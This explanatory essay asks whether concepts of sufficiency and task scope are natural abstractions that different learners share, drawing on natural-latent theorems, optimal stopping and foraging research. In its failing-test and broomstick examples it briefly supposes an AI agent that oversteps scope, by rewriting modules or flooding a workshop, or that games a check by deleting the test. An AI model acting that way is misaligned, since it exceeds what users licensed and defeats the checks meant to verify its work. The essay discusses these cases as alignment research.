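# Whether "enough" and reasonable scope are natural abstractions that learners converge on

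## What would it mean for "enough" to be a natural concept?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that very different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts if they study the same world. A learner here is anything that builds a model from data, such as a person, an animal, a neural network, or an idealised agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The hypothesis comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and its usual examples are physical things and quantities such as trees, gears and temperature. But people also have concepts that tell them when a floor is clean enough, when a punishment is out of proportion, and what a request to sort out the kitchen does not cover. It is much less clear that a learner unlike us would form these concepts, because whether a floor is clean enough depends on who it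 is for and what else they have to do, and not just on the floor's physical properties.

### The hypothesis and its three parts

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), independent alignment researcher John Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and set out a plan for testing it. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that is relevant far away from the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of other learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

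A box of gas is the standard example. It holds an enormous number of molecules, and every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. No real observer starts with perfect knowledge, so the details soon become useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box remain useful because collisions cannot change them. Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Plan* that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarise the gas by those few numbers. The summary depends very little on the observer. Wentworth's later work formalises the idea with natural latents, variables that explain all the dependence between parts of the data and that a learner can infer from each part alone.

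*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of this research programme, draws out a further claim that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A gear has a rotational speed and a temperature, and a learner may track either. Hardly any learner would track a weighted sum of the two, although there are infinitely many such sums and each carries some information about the gear. Discreteness would explain how people can learn words. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a baby who learns "apple" from one or two examples. For images a million bits long, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting apples from everything else. A learner with no prior preference among those rules would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures.

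Chan and colleagues think cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way as trees, so sufficiency could also be one even though people invented the tasks it applies to. But they find mixed evidence on whether learners converge, even for simpler material. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, while networks trained on one algebraic task represented the problem differently even though they had the same architecture and saw the same data in the same order.

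### One failing test

Suppose a user asks a software agent to fix one failing test, which is a short program that runs a piece of the code and checks the result. This test checks a function that counts the days between two dates, and the function returns one day too few. The agent could correct only the faulty line. It could correct the line and also tidy the file around it, renaming confusing variables and deleting unused code. Or it could rewrite the whole date module, which is old and would benefit.

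All three courses make the test pass, and four concepts bear on the choice among them.

- **Sufficiency** is having or doing enough for a purpose, so that more is not required. If the purpose was a correct count of days, the one-line change is sufficient.
- **Proportionality** is a fit between the size of a response and the size of what calls for it. A new module is a large response to a count that is off by one.
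- **Completion** is the point at which the task counts as done, which might be when this test passes, when every test in the project passes, or when a colleague has read the change and accepted it.
- **Scope** is the range of actions and effects that the request licenses.

The wording of the request does not settle its scope. The user's not mentioning variable names suggests that renaming them is out of scope, but the user didn't mention the faulty line either, and fixing it is in scope. Deleting the test would also remove the failure, but practically no programmer would accept that as a fix. The four concepts also don't always apply together. For example, tidying a few lines may be proportionate but still out of scope if another team owns the file.

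### Form, inputs and setting

The question of whether another learner would share our idea of enough has three parts. The first is the concept's form, which is that there is a limit past which more work on the request is unwelcome. The second is its inputs, the things the limit depends on. For the failing test, these would include the time a colleague needs to read the change, the risk of breaking something that now works, and how long the project is likely to last. The third is its setting, which is where the limit lies, whether after the one-line change or after the tidying.

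Suppose one team of programmers is cautious and another is tidy. The cautious team requires approval for every changed line and, by custom, changes as little as possible. The tidy team's custom is to leave any file in better order than they found it. Both teams have a limit, and both would send back the rewritten module. They would probably also list much the same considerations. But an agent that learned its idea of enough from the tidy team would clean up the file, and the cautious team would complain that it had overstepped. The two teams agree on form and inputs but differ on the setting. A learner less like us might differ on the inputs as well. A program that reads code with almost no effort has no reason of its own to count reading time, which is the cautious team's main reason for small changes.

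A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 critique of the hypothesis, makes a similar separation for length. Distance is a natural abstraction and the metre is not, since other cultures have measured in yards, cubits and stadia. But yards convert into metres by a fixed factor, and no such factor converts the tidy team's limit into the cautious team's. An outsider has to work out the limit from the costs the team bears or watch what the team accepts. If the costs determine the limit, a learner that knows them can calculate it, but if custom determines part of it, that part can't be worked out from knowledge about software.

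The gear illustrates a further difficulty. A team's limit weighs reading time against risk and the future state of the code, and the weights can vary smoothly between teams. This makes the limit look much like the weighted sum of speed and temperature, which hardly any learner would track. Each ingredient of "enough" could be a natural abstraction even if the blend were only one point on a continuum.

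### Two routes to a shared concept

Alignment writers have argued over a broader question, whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction. This claim can be read in two ways. It could mean that values like ours are a simple enough feature of the space of concepts that many alien civilisations would arrive at them on their own. Or it could mean that anyone who has to deal with people will end up representing what people value, because that is part of making sense of them. In one analogy from that debate, most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think up the exact shape of a human body, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a mental shorthand for it.

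A learner could reach the concept of "enough" by the same two routes. It could get there by direct convergence, without having to model people, or by convergence through people, because predicting them requires the concept.

Learners with different goals may still come to share concepts if they have to predict each other. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two programs that each play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, changing one square at a time. The programs differ only in their goals. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black middle. The paper suggests that each will form only the categories its own goal requires, so shared concepts come from shared goals and depend little on the world. A commenter replied by putting both players on one board, where each has to predict the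 other's moves. The player that scores only on the halves then needs "rim" and "middle" as well, because its rival's categories are now part of its environment.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from 2026, sorts concepts in a similar way by imagining aliens who land on Earth. The aliens should already have the concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects because they share our physics, and if they live at about our scale, they may well have containers, tools and obstacles too. They would learn about money, smiles and promises by studying Earth. The essay doesn't put "enough" in either group, but its form might belong with tools and obstacles, since any creature with limited energy has to stop one thing to start another. The cautious team's custom of making small changes seems much more like money, in that the aliens would have to learn it by studying us.

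Wentworth thinks the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are likely to be natural abstractions. He told AXRP that people care about pants, windows and trees, and very little about fluctuations in quantum fields. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions, and finds the wide differences in values across large cultural gaps the strongest argument that they aren't. He considers niceness and cooperation somewhat better candidates than values in general, but grants that the human versions may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, similarly argues that a specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but that some parts of human values and some of their inputs plausibly are. In the failing test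 example, the file, the test and the colleague's hour would then be natural abstractions, but it would remain open whether the judgment that an hour is too much is one.

That judgment may also depend on how the mind making it works. Alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky bases an objection on this dependence, and *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* offers a best guess that he basically rejects the hypothesis.

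### Why the answer matters for limited tasks

One proposal for safer AI is to build systems that carry out only limited jobs. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a general-purpose AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A companion article, *Task (AI goal)*, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by acting on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task in this sense, because more effort always yields more paperclips.

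The definition is hard to meet. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. To maximise its expected score, it must maximise the probability that the cauldron is that full by then. That probability never quite reaches 1, since the broomstick's camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises it slightly, so the broomstick always has a reason to fetch one. Under the remedy in the entry, the broomstick accepts any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95, carries it out and stops.

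The threshold gives the broomstick's task a limit, but a person chose the 90 per cent, the 0.95 and the one o'clock. The threshold doesn't limit the plan's scope, because a plan that floods the workshop also meets it, much as rewriting the module makes the test pass. Arbital qualifies the whole construction with "even assuming it was correctly identified", and the case for task-directed systems rests on the hope that it is easier to describe how to do one task safely than to describe everything people value.

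Two contributors to the discussion under Arbital's entry on task-directed systems disagree about that hope. One expects that a system could learn to avoid needless side effects, and to report large ones for checking, far more easily than it could learn all of human value. The other sees little hope of instructing a system to do this unless it predicts what the user would call a harm. They disagree, then, about whether a system can learn the concept of scope directly or only by predicting people's judgments.

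### What would count as evidence

In reply to the critique in *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth said what would prove him wrong. His hypothesis fails if learners with fairly general abilities and mostly the same environment form different abstractions because their constraints and goals differ. To test this for "enough", we should therefore compare learners for whom continuing takes different amounts of effort. Suppose a person, a foraging animal and a program that can keep working with almost no effort all stopped in response to the same considerations, and their limits moved the same way when those considerations changed. That would favour direct convergence on form and inputs. Evidence for direct convergence on the setting would have to come from learners that had no human data and still placed the limit where people do.

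Agreement among similar learners is much weaker evidence. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that it may reflect pressures the learners share rather than a feature of the world, and that it may also be shallow. Standard image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely visible change can make a classifier confident that the apple is a toaster. Similarly, an agent could match human judgment of how much is enough on a thousand routine bug fixes and differ on the first unusual one. Chan and colleagues note that similarities between human minds only weakly support the claim that a concept is universal, and that psychology may be more useful for finding evidence against it. Disagreement between cultures about the reasonable amount would count heavily against a natural setting, while agreement might only reflect something all people share, such as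 getting tired.

Another sign is whether people understand each other when they use the word. Wentworth told AXRP that if people keep getting confused because nobody has quite the same concept, there is probably no natural abstraction behind the word. Two programmers arguing over whether the tidying was "reasonable" might be in that position. They might also share the concept but disagree about what an hour is worth, and so about how much tidying is reasonable.

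Convergence through people predicts that a learner will put the limit where people do if it has studied people, and somewhere else if it hasn't. An agent that knew everything about dates and code but nothing about programmers might well rewrite the module.

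## Under what conditions must different learners share a concept?

Two learners can make the same predictions using different concepts. One programmer might predict which changes a team will accept by judging how cautious the team is, and another by remembering every past review and finding the closest match. If they always predict the same verdicts, the team's behaviour can't show whether the second programmer has the first one's concept of caution. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of problem well known. But *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one learner's concept can be worked out from another's.

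### Mediation and redundancy

The theorems concern two idealised agents, Alice and Bob. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values of two pieces of data, X1 and X2, but may disagree about any other data. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the agent infers rather than observes directly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. The guarantee must hold for any latent Bob uses, provided that both latents meet the mediation condition.

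Mediation means that the latent explains all the dependence between X1 and X2. For a latent L,

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

L is a mediator between X1 and X2 if, once you know L, X1 doesn't help you predict X2 any further. Suppose X1 and X2 are two batches of rolls of a die that may be loaded. The first batch helps predict the second only because it is evidence about how the die is loaded, so the loading is a mediator.

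Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. For a latent R, there must be two functions such that

R = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The colour of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is roughly redundant, since any small patch of the frame shows it. Real data are noisy, so the approximate version of the condition requires only that H(R | X1) and H(R | X2) are both at most some small number ε. H(R | X1) is the entropy of R given X1, which is the average uncertainty about R that remains once X1 is known, measured on a scale where a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

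A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and temperature is the standard example. Measuring either of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk is almost no help in predicting the detailed state of the other, so temperature also mediates. Wentworth and Lorell offer this example as an intuition, without a formal derivation.

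### Why translation requires a natural latent

Their first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. The exact case has a short proof. Suppose L mediates and R is redundant, and hold L fixed. X1 and X2 are now independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, because both are R. Independent quantities can only agree every time if neither of them varies, so each value of L leaves just one possible value of R. When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

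H(R | L) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

The first error is the dependence between X1 and X2 that L leaves unexplained. The second is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one piece of data.

If Alice's latent is natural, this theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines hers, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same information in different forms.

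The second theorem is that only a natural latent can give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, and X1 is one, since someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1 again. The guarantee must hold if Bob uses X1, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

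Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one.

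The exceptions come from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so for about 6 per cent of possible biases the second batch leaves real doubt about the first batch's median. That doubt is roughly one bit, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

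### An invented example: fair notice from a landlord

The same mathematics can apply to a limit that people set. In this invented example, tenants have views on how much notice a landlord should give before entering their home. Within each community, those views vary around a mean with a standard deviation of 12 hours. A learner new to a community knows only that its mean lies somewhere in a wide range. X1 is the answers of 500 people from one community, and X2 is the answers of another 500 from the same community.

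The exact community mean is a mediator, because once you know it, the first group's answers don't help predict the second group's. Each group's answers also determine the mean to within about half an hour, since 12 divided by the square root of 500 is 0.54. If the mean is rounded to a whole number of days, either group's answers will nearly always give the same number, except when the mean is close to a halfway point such as 36 hours. On average, a group leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, so any latent that fully explains the agreement between the groups must determine that value to within about 0.12 bits. Even a learner that explained the agreement in an alien way would have enough information to work out that fair notice here is about two days.

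The rounded value is only nearly a natural latent because it doesn't fully mediate between the two groups. Even among communities that all round to two days, if the first group averages 41 hours, the second probably averages about 41 hours too. Rounding to days leaves roughly three bits of this dependence unexplained. Other learners' mediators therefore determine the rounded value without being determined by it.

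A single person is a much poorer guide to the rounded value than a group. One tenant's answer leaves about 1.25 bits of uncertainty about it, so if X1 and X2 are one person each, the theorem's bound is about 2.5 bits. That is almost as much uncertainty as there is among six equally likely days. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500, because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows.

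If X1 and X2 instead come from different communities with unrelated means, X1 and X2 are independent, and the only quantity that both determine is a constant. The communities then share no informative latent about fair notice, and a learner that knows the limit in one is not guaranteed to share a concept with a learner from the other.

If both communities asked for more notice when tenants work longer hours, and working hours in the two communities rose and fell together, the communities' means would be related. The shared latent would then reflect working hours, one of the inputs to the limit. The form of the limit is harder to test this way. If every community expects some notice, that fact never varies, so it carries no information and the theorems hold for it trivially.

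The data in this example are people's opinions, so the guarantee covers only learners that predict opinions. It therefore supports convergence through people. Direct convergence would require a natural latent in data that contain no opinions, such as records of how long tenants take to get ready for a visit.

### How close to natural can a concept get?

An exact natural latent needs a quantity that can be computed from either X1 or X2 alone and that makes them independent once it is known. Real data hardly ever have one. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. Alice sees a fair toss and Bob sees a perfect copy, so they share one bit that each knows with certainty. If a fresh toss replaces Bob's copy 1 per cent of the time, the two observations still carry 0.955 bits of information about each other, but Alice and Bob can no longer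 each compute anything informative that is certain to match.

Explaining a correlation can also require more information than the correlation contains. If noise flips Bob's copy 10 per cent of the time, the two observations share 0.531 bits, but the simplest variable that fully explains their agreement contains 0.873 bits. Each observation alone therefore lacks some of the information in the explanation.

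A follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), turns this into an equation that holds for any two pieces of data. In it, redundancy error means what one piece of data would still add to our knowledge of the latent after we have seen the other:

total redundancy error = I(L; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + mediation error

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another. A latent that explains all the agreement between X1 and X2 has no mediation error, but any information it contains beyond what they share adds to its redundancy error.

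The exact mean in the landlord example has this drawback. Adding the second group's answers to the first halves the variance of the estimated mean, which gives half a bit more information about the mean, however large the groups are. Larger groups therefore never make the exact mean fully redundant, although they do determine it more precisely in hours.

For jointly normal pairs of data, the follow-up calculates the best possible trade-off between the two errors. As the data in each pair become almost perfectly correlated, no latent can get both errors below about a fifth of a bit. So two learners could have nearly the same idea of fair notice, but each would still have a little to learn from the other's evidence.

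The exact mean and the rounded value are also examples of two kinds of latent. No sample reveals the exact mean completely, but a learner can compute a rounded average from the answers it has. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems use a definition suited to the second kind. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that wherever a latent of the first kind is approximately natural, some latent of the second kind is too. The original proof failed because of an error, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

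### What the theorems leave open

The guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2, and it can fail badly if their predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows this with a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2^50. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convince either of them of the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

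How much this matters in practice is debatable. The 2024 article concedes that the two sets of predictions are intuitively very different, so the measure may be at fault. One commenter argued that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each theory and then try to find out which was true. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) avoids the problem by developing a version of the theory for agents that look for the shortest description of their data. In the landlord example, a similar disagreement would arise if one learner were nearly sure that two districts formed a single community and another were nearly sure that they didn't.

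Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Chan and colleagues criticised the research programme in 2023 for depending on this choice. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position shows which side they are both on, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and the redundancy would disappear. One possible answer is that physical influences are local, which favours treating separate regions of space as separate variables.

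Locality helps less in deciding who belongs to a community. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that you seem to need to pick out the dogs before you can find what all dogs have in common. Likewise, before a learner can find a community's idea of fair notice by comparing two groups of its members, it must know whose answers to include.

Even a perfect guarantee of translation wouldn't show that a learner uses the concept. Bob may store all 500 answers in X1, which determine the rounded value about as well as any summary could, without ever having thought about fair notice. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real learners to use the concept. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the dependence between X1 and X2, so a system with limited room for information should tend to keep it. It is also the largest variable that each piece of data determines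 alone, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. They present both reasons as intuitions, and neither theorem depends on them.

The translation may also be too hard to compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory, even though nobody could in practice recover the original from the scrambled version. If another learner's latent held our idea of fair notice in such a form, the theorems would still apply to it, but we couldn't recover the idea.

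### Which criticisms the 2025 paper answers

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems are a good answer to the complaint about infinite limits, because they need only two finite pieces of data and come with explicit error bounds. Chan and colleagues had objected to an earlier result in the programme, which described the information that survives an endless chain of steps, each carrying information on to the next. They pointed out that people's concepts work at finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier presentation of the framework, had already reported that the framework handles approximation well, unlike previous versions of the theory.

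The 2025 paper also gives precise conditions and full proofs for several central claims for which Chan and colleagues had found only rough proof sketches. It explicitly assumes agreement on the choice of variables, which is clearer but doesn't resolve the original difficulty. It doesn't solve the problem of scrambled information, because its theorems still measure information in bits without accounting for the work needed to use it.

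Chan and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem showed that training or natural selection would lead learners to form these concepts, and that the programme had produced few experiments. The 2025 paper mentions evidence that neural networks develop similar representations, but it adds no experiment of its own and proves nothing about how learners acquire their latents. A reviewer of the 2023 critique thought the programme should also cover which concepts a learner can acquire with realistic amounts of data and computation.

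The new theorems also do not show that natural abstractions form a discrete set. Suppose the two groups of tenants also answer questions about noise and overnight guests. A natural latent over all their answers would combine everything the groups have in common, and the theorems do not identify fair notice as a separate concept within it. One learner might store a separate limit for each question. Another might store a single score for how much the community values privacy, plus a few corrections. Both would have the same information, but only the first would have a distinct concept of fair notice.

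## Would any agent that pays for effort find a stopping point?

To learn the concept of "enough" without modelling people, a learner needs a source for it other than people's opinions. The best candidate is the time, energy or other resources that effort uses up. When every step uses some of these resources and brings in less than the step before, another step eventually isn't worth taking. An agent that does well for itself will stop there, whether it is a person looking for a flat, a bird feeding in a bush or a program searching a database. On this argument, any agent whose effort uses up its resources should have some notion of enough.

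### Satisficing

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a procedure that economists now call satisficing. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it. This is simpler than the traditional economic model, in which the decision-maker compares all the options and picks the best. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people facing a complicated choice make, or could make, the calculations the traditional model requires.

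Simon gives the example of a man selling his house who considers $15,000 acceptable. He would rather have $25,000, but offers arrive one by one and he must answer each before he sees the next, so he takes the first that is high enough. Settling for the first acceptable option can save a great deal of work. In two chess positions that Simon tried, there were about 10^24 legal sequences for the next sixteen moves, but he had to examine fewer than 100 of them because he was looking only for a clearly good one.

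The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller who gets three good offers in the first week will start to hold out for more.

In an appendix, Simon works out what a fully informed seller would do. Each day, the best acceptance price equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing well from then on. Calculating this price requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon thought real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, and that people find this "good enough".

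### Deriving the threshold

The informed seller's problem belongs to the theory of optimal stopping, and a simple case shows how the threshold depends on cost. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each look at a new offer costs c, and the agent can go back to the best offer so far, which is r. The next offer beats r with probability 1 − r. When it does, it beats r by (1 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

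(1 − r) × (1 − r)/2 = (1 − r)²/2

The agent should look again as long as this is more than c. The gain only shrinks as r rises, so once a look isn't worth its cost, no later look will be either. The threshold is the value of r at which gain and cost are equal:

(1 − r)²/2 = c, which gives r = 1 − √(2c)

| Cost per look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
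| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

In every row, the average accepted offer minus the total cost of looking equals the threshold. At a cost of 0.02, for example, 0.90 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.80. The threshold is Simon's acceptance price again, because the agent takes any offer at least as good as what it expects to gain, after costs, by continuing to look. A textbook chapter, *13.5 Search*, gives the same rule for shoppers, who should buy at any price below what they expect to spend in total if they keep looking.

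The result doesn't depend on the even spread of offers. Border's *Notes on Simple Job Search Models* derives a threshold wage for any reasonable distribution of offers. A better current offer lowers the expected gain from another search and raises the cost of turning the offer down, so the two balance at one wage. Even when searching is free, a deadline can create a threshold. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) considers someone who wants the lowest of a limited number of values between 0 and 1. If these are price quotes, a buyer should accept anything up to 0.5 with one quote still to come, 0.375 with two, and about 0.305 with three.

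So very different agents would use the same form of rule, but each agent's threshold would depend on its own costs. If each look costs a person 0.02 and a program 0.00005, the program would turn down 95 per cent of the offers that the person would accept. If looking cost the program nothing and there was no deadline, its threshold would be 1 and it would never stop.

### When a forager should leave

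Nearly all agents lose something by continuing a task, because they could spend the time on something else. The ecologist Eric Charnov applied this idea to foraging in 1976. His marginal value theorem concerns an animal that feeds in patches, such as a bird that eats berries from one bush and then flies to the next. The longer the bird stays at a bush, the fewer berries it finds per minute. To gain energy as fast as possible overall, it should leave when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

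If all patches are alike, g(T) is the food gained in a stay of length T, and t is the travel time, the average rate is g(T)/(T + t). It is highest when

g′(T) = g(T)/(T + t)

where g′(T) is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving. Suppose the yield of a bush falls by 1 per cent every second. If the next bush is 10 seconds away, the bird should leave after about 42 seconds, when the bush still yields two-thirds of its original rate. If the next bush is 50 seconds away, it should stay for about 86 seconds. Even a tireless bird has a reason to leave, because the next bush is fuller.

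Animals do tend to stay longer when patches are far apart, but they often don't leave at the predicted time. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) surveyed 26 studies that allowed a numerical comparison. In 23 of them the animals deviated from the optimum, and in 19 they usually stayed too long. In one of the studies that matched the prediction, 11 of 12 starlings left exactly when predicted. Bluegill sunfish stayed between 4 and 157 per cent too long. Male dung flies, for which the "patch" is a female and the gain is fertilised eggs, stopped mating about 14 per cent too early.

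Later experiments have also found overstaying. The rats in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* should have stayed for 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and they overstayed in every condition. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues, 2024) compared people searching screens for targets that earned money with gerbils poking their noses into food spouts. Rewards declined at a similar rate in both tasks. The gerbils, and the people who gave up fairly quickly, responded to falling returns much as the theorem predicts. But people varied far more than gerbils, even though they were all offered the same rates of pay. The more patient half went about 10 seconds without a find before moving on, and the other half about 4 seconds.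 Those who stayed longer on each screen earned less overall.

Nonacs thinks animals stay longer than the theorem predicts because they risk starving or being eaten, and the theorem includes only energy. In Nonacs's simulations, foragers that took account of their own reserves and of predators did best by staying longer than predicted.

In *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) propose instead that animals satisfice. In their model, an animal needs a minimum amount of energy and picks the option that would still provide it under the largest error in its estimates. Suppose a bird expects to gain 900 units of energy by staying where it is, or 1,000 by moving, minus 50 for the flight. Moving has the higher expected gain. But if the bird needs only 300 units, staying is safer, because it would still get enough if the food there fell about 67 per cent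 below its estimate, compared with 65 per cent for moving. If it needs 600, moving is safer.

Carmel and Ben-Haim count 19 of 26 studies as favouring satisficing and 4 as favouring the theorem. This is weaker support for satisficing than it seems, because 24 of the 26 were already in Nonacs's survey, and overstaying fits both explanations. A good test would vary how much the animals need, which Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure in the studies they reviewed. In one experiment in the survey that comes close to this test, blue jays fed beforehand overstayed more, as the satisficing model predicts, though a well-fed bird also has less reason to risk a flight.

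### Programs that learn to leave

Artificial agents can learn similar behaviour without human examples. Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 neural networks by trial and error in a simulated world with two patches. Each patch gave less reward the longer an agent stayed, and refilled when the agent entered the other patch. The agents learned to leave a patch before it ran out, and stayed about ten steps longer for every extra metre between patches.

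On average, the agents left 15.8 steps later than the theorem predicts. But the researchers had built them to value later rewards less than immediate ones, which makes the trip to a fresh patch less attractive. With this discounting included in the prediction, the average error was only 0.9 steps. The agents had converged on a good rule for their own preferences, and those preferences helped determine when they left a patch.

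In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue that leaving at the right time depends on being able to predict how the patch will change. Their agent with a learned world model left at about the right time. An agent without one stayed far too long, and another failed to learn the task. But Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of the three training methods to the task, and the agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained came close to the optimum without an explicit world model. A world model may make the rule easier to learn, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

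### Stopping without a concept

Stopping at a sensible point takes very little machinery. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* mentions that biologists have applied the marginal value theorem to viruses that multiply inside a bacterium and then burst it. The theorem helps explain how long the virus should wait before bursting the cell, and nobody thinks a virus has a concept of enough. *When Michaelis and Menten met Holling* reports that several plant species also fit the theorem when they divide their roots between rich and poor soil.

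Animals may be using rules that are almost as simple. Güldener and colleagues describe a giving-up rule that works like a timer. Every find resets the timer, and the animal leaves when it runs out. The animal doesn't need to know how good the patch or the rest of the habitat is. If prey are scattered so that finding some gives no information about how many are left, the best rule is even simpler, and the animal should leave every patch after the same fixed time. Neither rule contains anything that would carry over to a new kind of task, even though an observer could describe an animal following either one as knowing when it has had enough from a patch.

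In one trained agent that Wispinski and colleagues examined closely, the activity of some units rose during each visit to a patch and reached a similar level just before the agent left. It rose faster on visits that ended early, and it reached a higher level when the patches were further apart. Recordings from the brains of foraging monkeys show a similar build-up. This looks like an internal variable for when to leave, although Wispinski and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. They trained the agents on only one kind of task, so the results can't show whether the variable would help an agent decide when a floor is clean.

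A general concept would be more useful to an agent with many different jobs, since the agent could use it to compare the value of another hour on each job. That is a good reason to expect versatile agents to represent the value of continuing, but not yet a reason to expect them to represent sufficiency.

### "Not worth more" and "enough"

The bird leaves a bush when it isn't worth more of its time, then flies to another bush and goes on eating. Carmel and Ben-Haim point out that the theorem is about where to forage and does not cover giving up foraging to do something else. The bird has had enough food only when it has what it needs, perhaps to survive the night.

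Simon's seller could also have either kind of limit. Simon notes that a psychologist would place the boundary at the seller's aspiration level, while an economist would place it at the price where selling and waiting are equally attractive. If the seller needs $15,000 to pay for his next house, his aspiration level stays at $15,000 no matter how easily he can find buyers, whereas the economist's price changes with the market.

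The earlier calculation shows the difference if the agent has a purpose that any offer of at least 0.85 would serve. At a cost of 0.02 per look, the agent accepts any offer of at least 0.80, and a quarter of the offers it accepts are not good enough for the purpose. At a cost of 0.00005, it accepts only offers of at least 0.99 and rejects 93 per cent of those that would have served. Its threshold changes with the cost of looking, although the purpose requires 0.85 in both cases.

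Building the purpose into the payoff changes this. Suppose every offer of 0.85 or more is worth 1 to the agent and everything below is worth 0. Another look then gains 0.15 on average until the agent finds a good enough offer, and nothing afterwards. The two searchers now stop at the same place, as long as each look subtracts less than 0.15 from their payoff. But the 0.85 threshold came from the purpose, and the agent couldn't have worked it out from how much each look subtracts.

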